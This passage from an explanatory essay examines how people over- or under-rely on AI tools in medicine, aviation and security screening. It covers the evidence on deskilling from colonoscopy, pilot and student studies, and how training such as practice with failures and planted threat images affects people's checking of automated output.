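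People may also defer to human advice in much the same way. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy suffered about equally. In practice, an AI system's mistakes can affect more people. A flaw in a widely sold scan tool can mislead people reading scans in hundreds of hospitals in the same way, while a mistaken senior colleague misleads only the people who ask her.

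### Rejecting correct advice

Under-reliance is the opposite fault of giving correct output too little weight. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues note that senior clinicians may dismiss a correct AI alert because it conflicts with an impression they have already formed. In one trial, doctors gained almost nothing from access to GPT-4. One proposed explanation, so far untested, is that they dismissed its correct suggestions.

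False alarms give people a good reason to ignore a system. Hundreds of American hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays that Sánchez summarises, the model flagged 33 per cent of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 17 per cent of other patients. Sepsis is rare, and the evaluation's results imply about 66 cases in every 1,000 stays. The model would flag 22 of those, along with about 159 of the 934 patients without sepsis, so only about 12 per cent of its alerts would be correct.

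A doctor who ignored every alert would be right 88 times out of 100 but would dismiss every true warning. Telling her to trust the model more would waste her time, and little would change if she were told to trust it less. She needs a quick way to tell which alerts are worth following up, and if the patient's chart does not provide one, the hospital needs a better model. The 44 cases that the model never flagged are a separate danger, because a doctor who is reassured by the absence of an alert will make errors of omission.

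### How a team gains while its human check stays weak

The results of a very large trial of AI in breast screening seem at odds with the experiments on wrong advice. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups. The rate of cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, a check on the value of the higher detection, was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused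 harm.

This is far stronger evidence about screening than experiments with 27 or 10 readers. But MASAI's results describe the AI system, radiologists and procedure as a whole, and do not show how often a radiologist caught the AI's errors. A simple formula shows how the overall result can be good even when the human check is weak.

Let r be the share of cases in which the AI is right, a the share of right outputs that the person accepts, and w the share of wrong outputs that she accepts. The team's accuracy is then

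A = r·a + (1 − r)(1 − w)

The first term covers correct outputs that the person accepts, and the second covers wrong outputs that she rejects. The formula assumes that she corrects every wrong output she rejects, and that rejecting a correct output always leads to an error. In practice, a radiologist who rejects a wrong BI-RADS category may choose another wrong one, and a radiologist who doubts a correct category may return to it after asking a colleague.

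With r = 0.9, a = 0.95 and w = 0.6, the formula gives A = 0.855 + 0.04 = 0.895. If the person would be right in 80 per cent of cases working alone, using the AI raises accuracy by almost ten percentage points. However, she still accepts 60 per cent of the AI's errors. These figures are invented, and the table shows the results of varying them for 1,000 cases.

| | r | a | w | AI errors she lets through | Right outputs she spoils | A |
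|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 60 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 0.895 |
| Same AI, better check | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 30 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 0.925 |
| Same AI, no check at all | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 0.900 |
| Better AI, weaker check | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 36 of 40 | 48 of 960 | 0.916 |

In the starting example, the team does slightly worse than the AI would alone, because the person catches 40 errors but introduces 45. She improves on the AI only if the share of cases where she corrects an error, (1 − r)(1 − w), is greater than the share where she introduces one, r(1 − a). This gets harder as the AI improves. At r = 0.98, a person who still accepts 60 per cent of wrong outputs catches 8 errors in 1,000 cases, so she does harm on balance if she rejects more than 8 of the 980 right outputs. This count treats all errors as equal, but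 catching 40 missed bleeds would be well worth 45 unnecessary second scans.

The flight data fit the formula. If the aid's silences count as wrong advice, Skitka's averages give r = 0.88, a = 0.94 and w = 0.53, and a team accuracy of 0.887. The aided students let through more than half of the aid's errors, but they were still more accurate than the unaided students, who scored 0.837, and only slightly more accurate than the aid alone, at 0.88.

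A warning about over-reliance can reduce accuracy if it only makes people more sceptical of everything. Suppose it lowers w from 0.6 to 0.5 in the starting example, but also lowers a from 0.95 to 0.85. More of the AI's errors are caught, but accuracy falls from 0.895 to 0.815. An employer needs to know both rates to judge a supervisor.

A weak check matters even when the overall result is acceptable. One reason is that AI systems get worse when conditions change, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. Rearranging the formula gives A = (1 − w) + r(a + w − 1), so the team's accuracy falls by a + w − 1 points for each point the AI loses. With a = 0.95 and w = 0.6, that is 0.55 points. If the AI's accuracy drops from 0.9 to 0.7, the team's drops from 0.895 to 0.785. If the person accepted only 10 per cent of wrong outputs, the team's accuracy would drop only from 0.945 to 0.935.

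This calculation holds a and w fixed while the AI deteriorates. People might notice the extra errors and check more carefully, as Parasuraman's constant group did to some extent after the routine shut down. But that group was responding to a total failure, and it still did not catch up with the variable group. Users of a scan tool that becomes a little worse on images from one scanner have much less reason to change their habits.

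## How AI and automation affect skill

The formula for a team's accuracy treats a person's ability to spot wrong outputs as fixed. That ability may change over months or years, because people who work with an AI system do less of the task themselves. An experienced radiologist may lose some of her skill at reading scans, and a trainee may never develop it. In either case, the hospital's staff would miss more of the system's errors and would read scans less well when the system is down.

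### Lost skill, missing skill and lower effort

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Failure to acquire skill means that a learner never develops a skill because the system did the work from the start. Suppose a radiologist with twenty years' experience finds fewer bleeds unaided after five years with a scan tool than she did before. She has been deskilled, and some refresher practice may be enough to restore her skill. A younger colleague who trained with the tool and finds equally few bleeds unaided never acquired the skill, so he needs to learn it from the beginning.

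People can also do worse because they are making less effort. A complacent radiologist may read images as well as ever once the hospital switches the tool off and tells her that she alone is responsible for the reading. The British breast-screening readers who missed more cancers with AI prompts had the prompts on screen at the time, so their results are evidence of over-reliance and don't measure deskilling.

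To separate these effects, researchers have to measure unaided performance, with the system off, before and after a period of AI use. They also need a comparison group that went without AI over the same period. Suppose AI users' unaided scores fall from 80 to 74 in a year, while the comparison group's fall from 80 to 77. The effect of AI is the difference between the two changes:

(74 − 80) − (77 − 80) = −3

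AI use then explains three of the six points. The other three might be due to a harder test or a change in the patients. Studies of learners don't need the first measurement if the material is new to everyone and researchers randomly assign people to groups. Lower effort is harder to rule out, because someone used to a tool may also try less hard on a test without it.

Ordinary records are a poor substitute for a study of how AI affects skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) gives the example of students who scored much higher on assignments with AI available than in supervised exams without it. The gap cannot be attributed to AI or taken as a measure of missing skill, because the assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes.

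### How skills fade without practice

Psychologists studied skill decay, the loss of trained skill without practice, long before AI systems were common. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, combined 189 results from 53 articles. The loss was close to zero immediately after training and reached 1.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary) after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of that size leaves an average trainee at a level that about 92 per cent of trainees exceeded at the end of the course.

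Skill faded more on mental tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that demand accuracy than on tasks that demand speed. This is a concern for supervisors of AI systems, whose work is mostly mental and depends mainly on accuracy. However, the one-year figure applies to people who did not practise at all. A radiologist who uses an AI scan tool still looks at scans every day and has many years of practice, so her skill should fade more slowly than that of someone who took a course and never used what they learned.

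Stephen Casner and colleagues compared pilots' physical and mental skills in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation, graded the flying and asked the pilots what they were thinking about. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, including those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of flying by hand, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step or recognising that an instrument had failed.

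Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight while the automation was flying did worse on these mental tasks. Casner and colleagues concluded that keeping such skills may depend on how actively pilots follow what the automation does. This is plausible, but the link could also run the other way, since pilots who find navigation hard to follow may be more likely to let their minds wander. The study also had no earlier measurements of the same pilots to show whether their skills had declined. Still, pilots have to show that they can navigate by instruments to qualify, so loss of skill is the most likely explanation for the gaps.

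Hand control also fades eventually. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann found that long-haul pilots, who make few landings, flew a manual approach less precisely than short-haul pilots. The two results are compatible, because a pilot can fly less precisely than her colleagues and still fly well enough. An examiner who only watches how smoothly a pilot handles the aircraft could miss a decline in the skills that fade most.

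### The Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies

The most direct evidence on deskilling from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor, the endoscopist, inspects the large bowel with a flexible camera. The endoscopist looks for polyps, which are growths on the bowel wall, and especially for adenomas, which are polyps that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. AI tools mark suspected polyps on the live video.

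*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The tool was on for some days and off for others. The paper compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction and in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma (the chance of finding one divided by the chance of not finding one) were 0.69 times their earlier level.

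*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen endoscopists each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, performing 5,013 examinations in total. Seven were inexperienced, having previously done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. Neither this group nor the other six endoscopists showed a clear gain or loss between the first phase and the last.

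| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Examinations without AI | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
| Timing of the later examinations | On AI-free days, while AI was in use on other days | After AI had gone |
| What counted as success | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, as judged by the endoscopist |
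| Detection rate, before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% and 27.2%; inexperienced: 31.9% and 36.3% |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | Experienced: 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12); inexperienced: 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

Neither study had a comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI. This matters more for the Polish study because the country suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, halfway through the study, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The waiting-list patients may differ from earlier patients in ways that nobody recorded.

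In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) considers it likely that such differences still affect the result after the statistical adjustment. She also points out that the study has no data on withdrawal time, the time an endoscopist takes to draw the camera back out, which is when most of the inspection happens. If busier schedules led to quicker examinations, the detection rate could have fallen even if AI had no effect.

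The examinations with AI in the second period give another reason for doubt, because their detection rate was 25.3 per cent, lower than the 28.4 per cent the same centres had achieved without AI a few months earlier. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, but the figures would also fit a real decline in the endoscopists' performance that the tool only partly made up for.

The fall was also very uneven. Fourteen male endoscopists did about three-quarters of the examinations without AI, and their rate went from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance. The five women's rate went from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones even when nothing else changes.

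Even if AI caused the fall, lost skill would be a strange explanation for it. The endoscopists had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and the change appeared within about three months. They also kept practising without AI, doing 795 such examinations in the first period and 648 in the second. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. That is closer to lower effort than to deskilling, the term used in the study's title. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because more practice helps people regain lost skill but may do little if they have stopped trying as hard.

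The Norwegian trial was designed to follow the same endoscopists through all its phases, but three of the seven inexperienced endoscopists did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase, after about 90 to 110 each in the first. Their detection rates had been among the lower ones, so the group's average rose when they did a smaller share of the examinations. If all seven had kept their initial detection rates, this shift alone would have raised the group's rate from 31.9 to 35.8 per cent, which is almost all of the rise to 36.3 per cent. The odds ratio of 1.03 is a better measure of the change because it takes account of differences between endoscopists.

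The patients also changed, and the odds ratios for the last phase do not account for this. In that phase, the inexperienced group's patients were older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Both changes make polyps easier to find, so they could hide a modest loss of skill. In the experienced group, a smaller share of patients came for surveillance after earlier polyps or cancer. Surveillance patients often have new polyps, so the ratio of 0.93 may exaggerate any loss.

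"No clear loss" is also a weaker finding than "no loss". For an experienced group that starts at 28.3 per cent, the interval from 0.76 to 1.12 corresponds to a later rate of about 23 to 31 per cent. A drop to 23 per cent would be a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one.

The two studies' results therefore differ less than their headlines suggest. Their intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, although an overlap does not prove that two results agree. Comparing the ratios directly, before any adjustment for patients, is a fairer test. Dividing Poland's 0.70 by Norway's 0.93 for experienced endoscopists gives 0.75, with an interval of roughly 0.55 to 1.03. That interval only just includes 1, the value for no difference, so chance could explain the gap.

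The choice of measure could also affect whether a study finds a loss of skill. An endoscopist who starts to overlook tiny adenomas will have a lower adenoma detection rate, but her detection rate for polyps of 5 millimetres or more will stay the same. The Polish data offer some support for this, because the average number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, did not change. However, advanced adenomas are rare, and the study was too small to detect a moderate drop in their detection.

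Pedersen and colleagues prefer an explanation based on timing. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the harm may be temporary and end when people stop using the tool. A Japanese study makes this less convincing. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so aided and unaided examinations continued side by side for three years. Detection without AI did not decline over 4,712 matched examinations, and endoscopists who were good detectors at the start kept improving. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) adds that 53 endoscopists took part and that the study was not randomised. Endoscopists may also have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could mask some harm from AI.

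A simpler possibility is that the experienced Norwegians paid little attention to the AI, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. If so, it was unlikely to change how they worked without it.

Sánchez classes the evidence for deskilling as a signal, meaning it comes from a single study or from designs open to confounding. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in detecting early bowel cancer, calls the colonoscopy studies inconsistent. I think the Polish result on its own is poor evidence that experienced endoscopists lost skill, and somewhat better evidence that their performance changed in some way. Budzyń and colleagues described their work as hypothesis-generating when they replied to critics. A trial would be far more informative if it assigned endoscopists, rather than days, to work with or without AI and then tested everyone without it.

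The dispute also matters for measuring how much AI helps. In the second Polish period, examinations with AI had a detection rate 2.9 percentage points higher than those without it, but 3.1 points lower than examinations in the period before AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because their endoscopists had already become worse at working without it. Zhou replies that nobody can tell without checking, for each trial, whether the doctors doing the unaided examinations had used AI before. A hospital can avoid the problem by recording unaided performance before it introduces a new tool.

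### Learning with AI from the start

The evidence on learners is stronger, because researchers can assign people to learn with or without AI and test them afterwards. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports such an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. The students reviewed mathematics with their teacher, practised on problems and then sat an exam with no help. During practice, some used a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, some used a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers, and a comparison group had only their books and notes. Teachers had supplied the tutoring version with solutions and common mistakes.

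Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent better in practice than the comparison group, then 17 per cent worse in the exam. Students with the tutoring version scored 127 per cent better in practice and about the same as the comparison group in the exam. The tutoring version's hints prevented the harm, but did not measurably improve exam results. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have wrongly concluded that both groups had learned more than the comparison group. The students with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less.

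In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic report a similar effect in adults who already had relevant skills. They asked programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar Python library. The main experiment had 52 participants, mostly junior, and half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent. The AI group had finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

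Programmers who worked without the AI assistant outscored those who used it by the widest margin on questions about debugging, which means finding out why code goes wrong. They had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which is probably how they learned to debug. The result is a concern for employers who expect programmers to supervise AI-written code, because debugging is a large part of that job. However, the quiz came immediately after one short session, so it cannot show whether the gap would persist after months of using the library at work.

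Participants in the AI group who let the assistant write all the code, or who kept handing it their errors to fix, averaged below 40 per cent on the quiz. Those who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65 per cent or more, close to the group without AI. They also finished faster than anyone except the people who delegated everything. A few participants had the assistant write code and then questioned it until they understood the result, and they also did well.

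These patterns are encouraging, but they come from small groups, some with only two people, and participants chose how to work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* therefore treats the way people used AI in this trial as observed, whereas assignment to the trial's two main groups was random. More curious or more able programmers may ask more conceptual questions and also learn more, whatever tool they have. Bastani and colleagues' comparison of two chatbots is better evidence that the way AI helps makes a difference, because the students did not choose which chatbot they got.

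Lower effort may explain part of these results. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. After working with AI, people did worse without it and were more likely to give up. People don't lose their ability to read during an experiment, so at least some of the drop must have another cause. Liu suggests that AI accustoms people to immediate answers. Even a temporary loss of effort can leave a trainee with a permanent gap in skill, because people learn hard things partly by persisting with them.

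A system can prevent people from learning even if it gives them no answers. Matthew Beane spent two years observing surgical training at five American hospitals and interviewed people at 13 for *Shadow Learning* (2019). In traditional open surgery, the surgeon needs help, so the trainee holds back tissue, then sews, then takes over larger parts of the operation as she improves. A surgical robot makes no decisions, but it lets the surgeon do nearly everything alone from a console, so the trainee spends much of the operation watching.

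In fieldwork on robotic surgery, only a minority of trainees became competent, largely by bending the rules. They specialised in robotic work early at the expense of their general training, practised with videos and simulators outside the operating theatre, and operated near the limit of their ability with less supervision than the hospital's policy required. Patients bore some of the risk of this unsupervised practice, and the trainees who did not bend the rules qualified with little skill. Fieldwork of this kind can show how training breaks down, but not how often.

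If an AI system writes the first draft of every contract, the senior lawyer no longer needs a junior to do it, and the junior loses the practice that would have taught her what a contract should contain. The firm may also hire fewer juniors. Telling a junior to use AI thoughtfully would not help her much, because nobody gives her drafting work.

AI can also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the first 1,000 examinations that six Polish endoscopists each did without AI after training. The three who had trained with a polyp-detection tool found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of patients, against 30.3 per cent for the other three. They also found more sessile lesions, flat growths that are easy to overlook, at 12.5 against 7.1 per cent.

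The study covered 6,000 examinations but compared only three AI-trained endoscopists with three others. Detection rates vary a lot between endoscopists, so the AI-trained group may have been better from the start, and there is no baseline to rule this out. The AI-trained endoscopists also spent about a minute longer on each withdrawal, although withdrawal times were missing for 38 per cent of examinations. Orzeszko and colleagues think the tool's frequent alerts taught these endoscopists to look more thoroughly.

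The Norwegian trial gives this hopeful result only limited support. Its inexperienced endoscopists detected polyps in 39.5 per cent of examinations while the tool was on, up from 31.9 per cent, but the researchers could not show that the gain lasted once the tool was removed. On the related skill of judging a polyp's type from its appearance, *Upskilling of Optical Diagnosis Performance Over Time with Computer Assisted Diagnosis Use*, a conference abstract by Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues (2026), argues that endoscopists can learn from a tool's real-time feedback.

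The results may differ because a polyp detector leaves more work to the learner than a chatbot does. A trainee endoscopist still has to steer the camera, expose every fold of the bowel and decide what to do about each mark, and an unexpected mark immediately shows her what she overlooked. A student who copies a chatbot's solution gets no such feedback because she made no attempt of her own. When AI use preserved learning in these experiments, the learner did the reasoning and the system gave hints, explained concepts or answered questions about finished work. A junior lawyer could get much of the same benefit by drafting a contract herself before comparing it with the AI system's draft.

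### Which skills are worth keeping

Some lost skills are no cause for regret. Few office workers can still do long division quickly, for example, and hardly anyone minds. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study it discusses, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the change in endoscopists as "skill reallocation": when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and can attend more to others. An endoscopist who leaves some of the spotting to AI might take more care to expose hidden parts of the bowel. They compare this with the use of calculators and autopilots, and say it becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need if the automation is absent, degraded or misleading.

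The Polish study did not measure the other parts of the task, so it cannot show whether such a reallocation took place. The objection is still sound in general. Practice takes time that people could spend on something more useful, and an employer that tried to preserve every old skill would waste a lot of that time, so employers need a way to choose which skills to preserve.

Automation leaves people to take over when the system fails and to check its output, so a workable criterion is that an organisation should maintain the skills they need for either job. People may not need a skill during a failure if the work can wait or a replacement is available, and they may not need it for checking if they can recognise a wrong result another way.

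Calculators very rarely get a sum wrong, and a broken one is easy to replace, so hardly anybody needs long division as a backup. But people do press the wrong keys, and the result then looks as exact as any other. A nurse who calculates an infusion and gets 50 millilitres instead of 5 has to notice that the number is far too large. This requires estimation, which is much easier to maintain than the ability to calculate precisely by hand. The calculator analogy therefore supports giving up most of an old skill while keeping the part needed to catch errors.

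**Hand-flying.** If the autopilot fails in flight, the crew has to take over, so pilots need to be able to fly by hand. Aviation authorities encourage airlines to let them practise for this reason. Pilots also need the mental skills that Casner and colleagues found to be weaker. A pilot who has kept track of the aircraft's position can notice that the flight computer is heading for the wrong point, even when nothing has failed. An airline with only a few hours of simulator time for each pilot would do well to spend a good part of it on navigation and diagnosis without the usual displays, and not only on smooth landings. Pilots don't need older skills such as navigating by the stars, because an airliner has several independent systems for finding its position.

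If the AI tool that reads scans goes down for a day, routine breast screening can usually wait, but a patient with a suspected brain bleed cannot. A hospital with an emergency department therefore needs radiologists who can read head scans unaided at any hour. The need to check the tool's output is an even stronger reason to maintain the skill of reading scans unaided, and it applies to routine screening too. If the tool misses a bleed, the radiologist who signs the report can find it only by reading the image herself, so her approval depends entirely on her skill at this.

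Staff would need different skills if a hospital no longer relied on a person to check each scan. Sánchez describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes of a system that detects retinopathy, an eye disease, with no specialist reading the images at the point of care. It identified 87.2 per cent of people with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of those without it, which met the targets set in advance. With such a system, far fewer people need to be able to read retinas, and the staff who take the photographs do not. But the system still missed about 13 of every 100 people with the disease, so somebody has to audit its results, and eye specialists have to examine the people it refers.

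Employers could exploit the criterion by assuming that a system will never fail and concluding that no skill is worth keeping. They should have to show how often the system fails, how people find out and what they do next. The standard of proof should be higher where a lost skill would be hard to recover. A hospital can retrain radiologists who are out of practice, but if it has not produced a competent radiologist for a generation, it has nobody left to teach new ones.

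Some tasks that an AI system could do are still worth giving to people as practice. A trainee radiologist might read hundreds of normal brain scans that an AI system could have cleared without her. Reading them teaches her what a healthy brain looks like, and without that knowledge she cannot recognise when the tool is wrong. Before automating the routine work of junior staff, employers should therefore identify which later skills depend on it and, if they go ahead, find another way to teach those skills.

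## What training can and cannot change

Instruction on a system's limits is meant to correct people's beliefs about it, and practice with failures is meant to make them check it more closely. Simulator sessions let people rehearse events they rarely face at work, and recurrent training keeps skills from fading. AI literacy courses try to improve people's judgement about AI in general. Researchers have tested some of these methods much more thoroughly than others, and training that reduces one kind of error often has no effect on another.

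### Warnings and practice with failures

Skitka's students followed most of their aid's wrong instructions even after being warned that it could fail. In her follow-up experiment with pairs, Skitka trained some participants about automation bias and the errors it causes. The training reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. One possible reason is that people can question a wrong instruction but have no cue to check when the aid fails to alert them to a problem.

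In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested a stronger method, letting trainees experience the failures. Their 24 participants supervised a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended remedies. During training, some participants received wrong diagnoses, while the others were told only that the aid could fail. The researchers measured complacency directly by recording how much relevant information each person checked before accepting a diagnosis. Participants who had experienced failures checked significantly more, but still not everything they should have.

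*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes a companion experiment that showed how specific this benefit is. Engineering students supervised the simulated air supply of a spacecraft. They first learned to find faults by hand, then trained with an aid that raised the alarm and diagnosed the fault. All the students heard that the aid could fail, but for half it also missed two of the ten faults in training. In the test, the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth of 14 faults and misdiagnosed the last.

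Eighty per cent of the students who had only heard the warning overlooked the tenth fault, compared with 18 per cent of those who had practised with missed faults. By the thirteenth fault the figures were 22 and 18 per cent, probably because the first group had learned the same lesson from the tenth. The practice did not help students reject the wrong diagnosis. Seventy-four per cent of them followed it, in almost equal numbers from both groups, and about a fifth of those who did had looked up everything they needed to prove it wrong.

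These percentages come from about ten people per group, tested on the day they trained, so they don't show how long the benefit lasts. They suggest that trainees need to practise with each kind of failure. If a hospital shows its radiologists only bleeds that the scan tool missed, they may remain just as ready to accept a false mark on healthy tissue. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey report another experiment with this kind of aid, in which experiencing failures affected people's behaviour more than seeing the aid work well did.

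Parasuraman and Manzey nevertheless wrote in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that simple practice cannot overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The experiments support this if "prevent" means "eliminate", but the drop from 80 to 18 per cent shows that training can still help.

### Planting threats in airport X-rays

Airport security screeners practice spotting rare threats during their normal work. A screener may look at thousands of bags without seeing a bomb, and people are worse at spotting rare targets than common ones. Threat image projection inserts false threats into the X-ray images. This gives screeners practice and feedback, and it gives the airport a record of how many of the false threats they find.

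*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes how threat image projection worked at one European airport. The system stored about 1,000 X-ray images of bombs, guns, knives and other items, each item from four angles. While a screener inspected passengers' bags, the software inserted a stored threat at a random position in about 3 of every 100 images. A screener who suspected a threat pressed a button, and the screen immediately showed whether the threat was a planted one. If it was, she inspected the bag's image again with the planted threat removed. Otherwise, the bag went for a further search. The software recorded each planted threat as a hit or a miss.

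At many airports, a screener who finds too small a share of planted threats must retrain and pass an image test before returning to the X-ray machine, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022).

Buser and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 planted threats shown to 728 screeners over four years. The average hit rate rose, but this is weak evidence that the practice made people better at finding threats. Screeners may have got used to the stored images, and the study had no comparison group working without them.

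There is better evidence for the method as a test. A test is reliable if people's scores would come out much the same on another set of images. Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Buser and colleagues found that it rose with the number of planted threats as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts:

r₂ = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁)

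Here r₁ is the reliability of a test and r₂ is that of one k times as long. In the first half-year, 93 planted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, so twice as many would give 1.4 / 1.7, or about 0.82. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication, but testing specialists recommend at least 0.8 if a poor score has consequences for the person. On average over the four years, a reliability of 0.8 required 214 planted threats and 0.9 required 481. The number needed went up as hit rates rose, because a test that nearly everyone finds easy cannot separate good screeners from excellent ones.

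Screeners with higher hit rates on planted threats were also better at finding real prohibited items. The airport ran 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle such items through in their bags, and the screeners caught 79 per cent. A hit rate one standard deviation higher was associated with almost 1.5 times the odds of catching the item. Screeners found a larger share of the planted threats than of the smuggled items, so a screener with a 90 per cent hit rate is likely to catch less than 90 per cent of real threats.

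Some planted threats are easy to find because they look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection*, 51 screeners rated 600 of these images and judged that about a third either had visible flaws, such as a bomb passing through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger then had 83 other screeners search the same images. Threats at an odd angle to the objects around them were easier to find. The researchers estimate that this flaw lowered the miss rate at the airport only slightly, from 12.8 per cent to 11.7.

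The hit rate also leaves out false alarms. Screeners stop bags for ordinary reasons, such as a large bottle of liquid, and the system at this airport could not separate those stops from mistaken suspicions of a threat. Screeners may also wrongly assume a bag is safe once the screen shows that no threat was planted in it. This is one reason Buser and colleagues want airports to keep running covert tests.

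Employers could plant errors in AI output in the same way, but many would struggle to plant enough of them. At this airport's rate, a screener encounters 100 planted threats in about 3,450 bags. A radiologist who checked 50 head scans a day would need 69 working days to encounter 100 planted errors, and a lawyer who checked ten AI-drafted contracts a week would need more than six years. The number needed will differ between jobs, but for work like the lawyer's, an employer would need a separate test with a much higher share of errors. An employer who plants errors in live work must also remove every one before it affects a patient or client.

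### Simulators and refresher training

A simulator can reproduce a failure that is too rare or dangerous to practise at work, but people may learn the exercise instead of the skill. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Stephen Casner and colleagues gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that every pilot has to practise regularly. The pilots responded well when each event happened as it had in training. When the same events came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly from pilot to pilot. Their training had given them little practice in recognising when to use the responses they had learned.

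A similar exercise for supervisors of AI systems would be a session called "finding the tool's errors", in which everyone expects errors. It teaches people what the errors look like, but not how to notice one among hundreds of correct outputs when they are busy. Trainers can make the training more realistic by leaving some sessions free of errors and varying when and how errors appear in the others.

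The main question about recurrent training is how often to repeat it. *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (Anderson and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial in which health workers practised resuscitation on a manikin for a few minutes at a time. After a year, 58 per cent of those who had practised monthly performed excellent resuscitation, compared with 26 per cent of those who had practised every three months and 15 per cent of those who had practised once a year. Resuscitation is largely a physical skill, so the best interval for checking AI output may be different. But mental skills generally fade faster, so a yearly refresher seems too infrequent for supervisors who get no other practice.

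### AI literacy courses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

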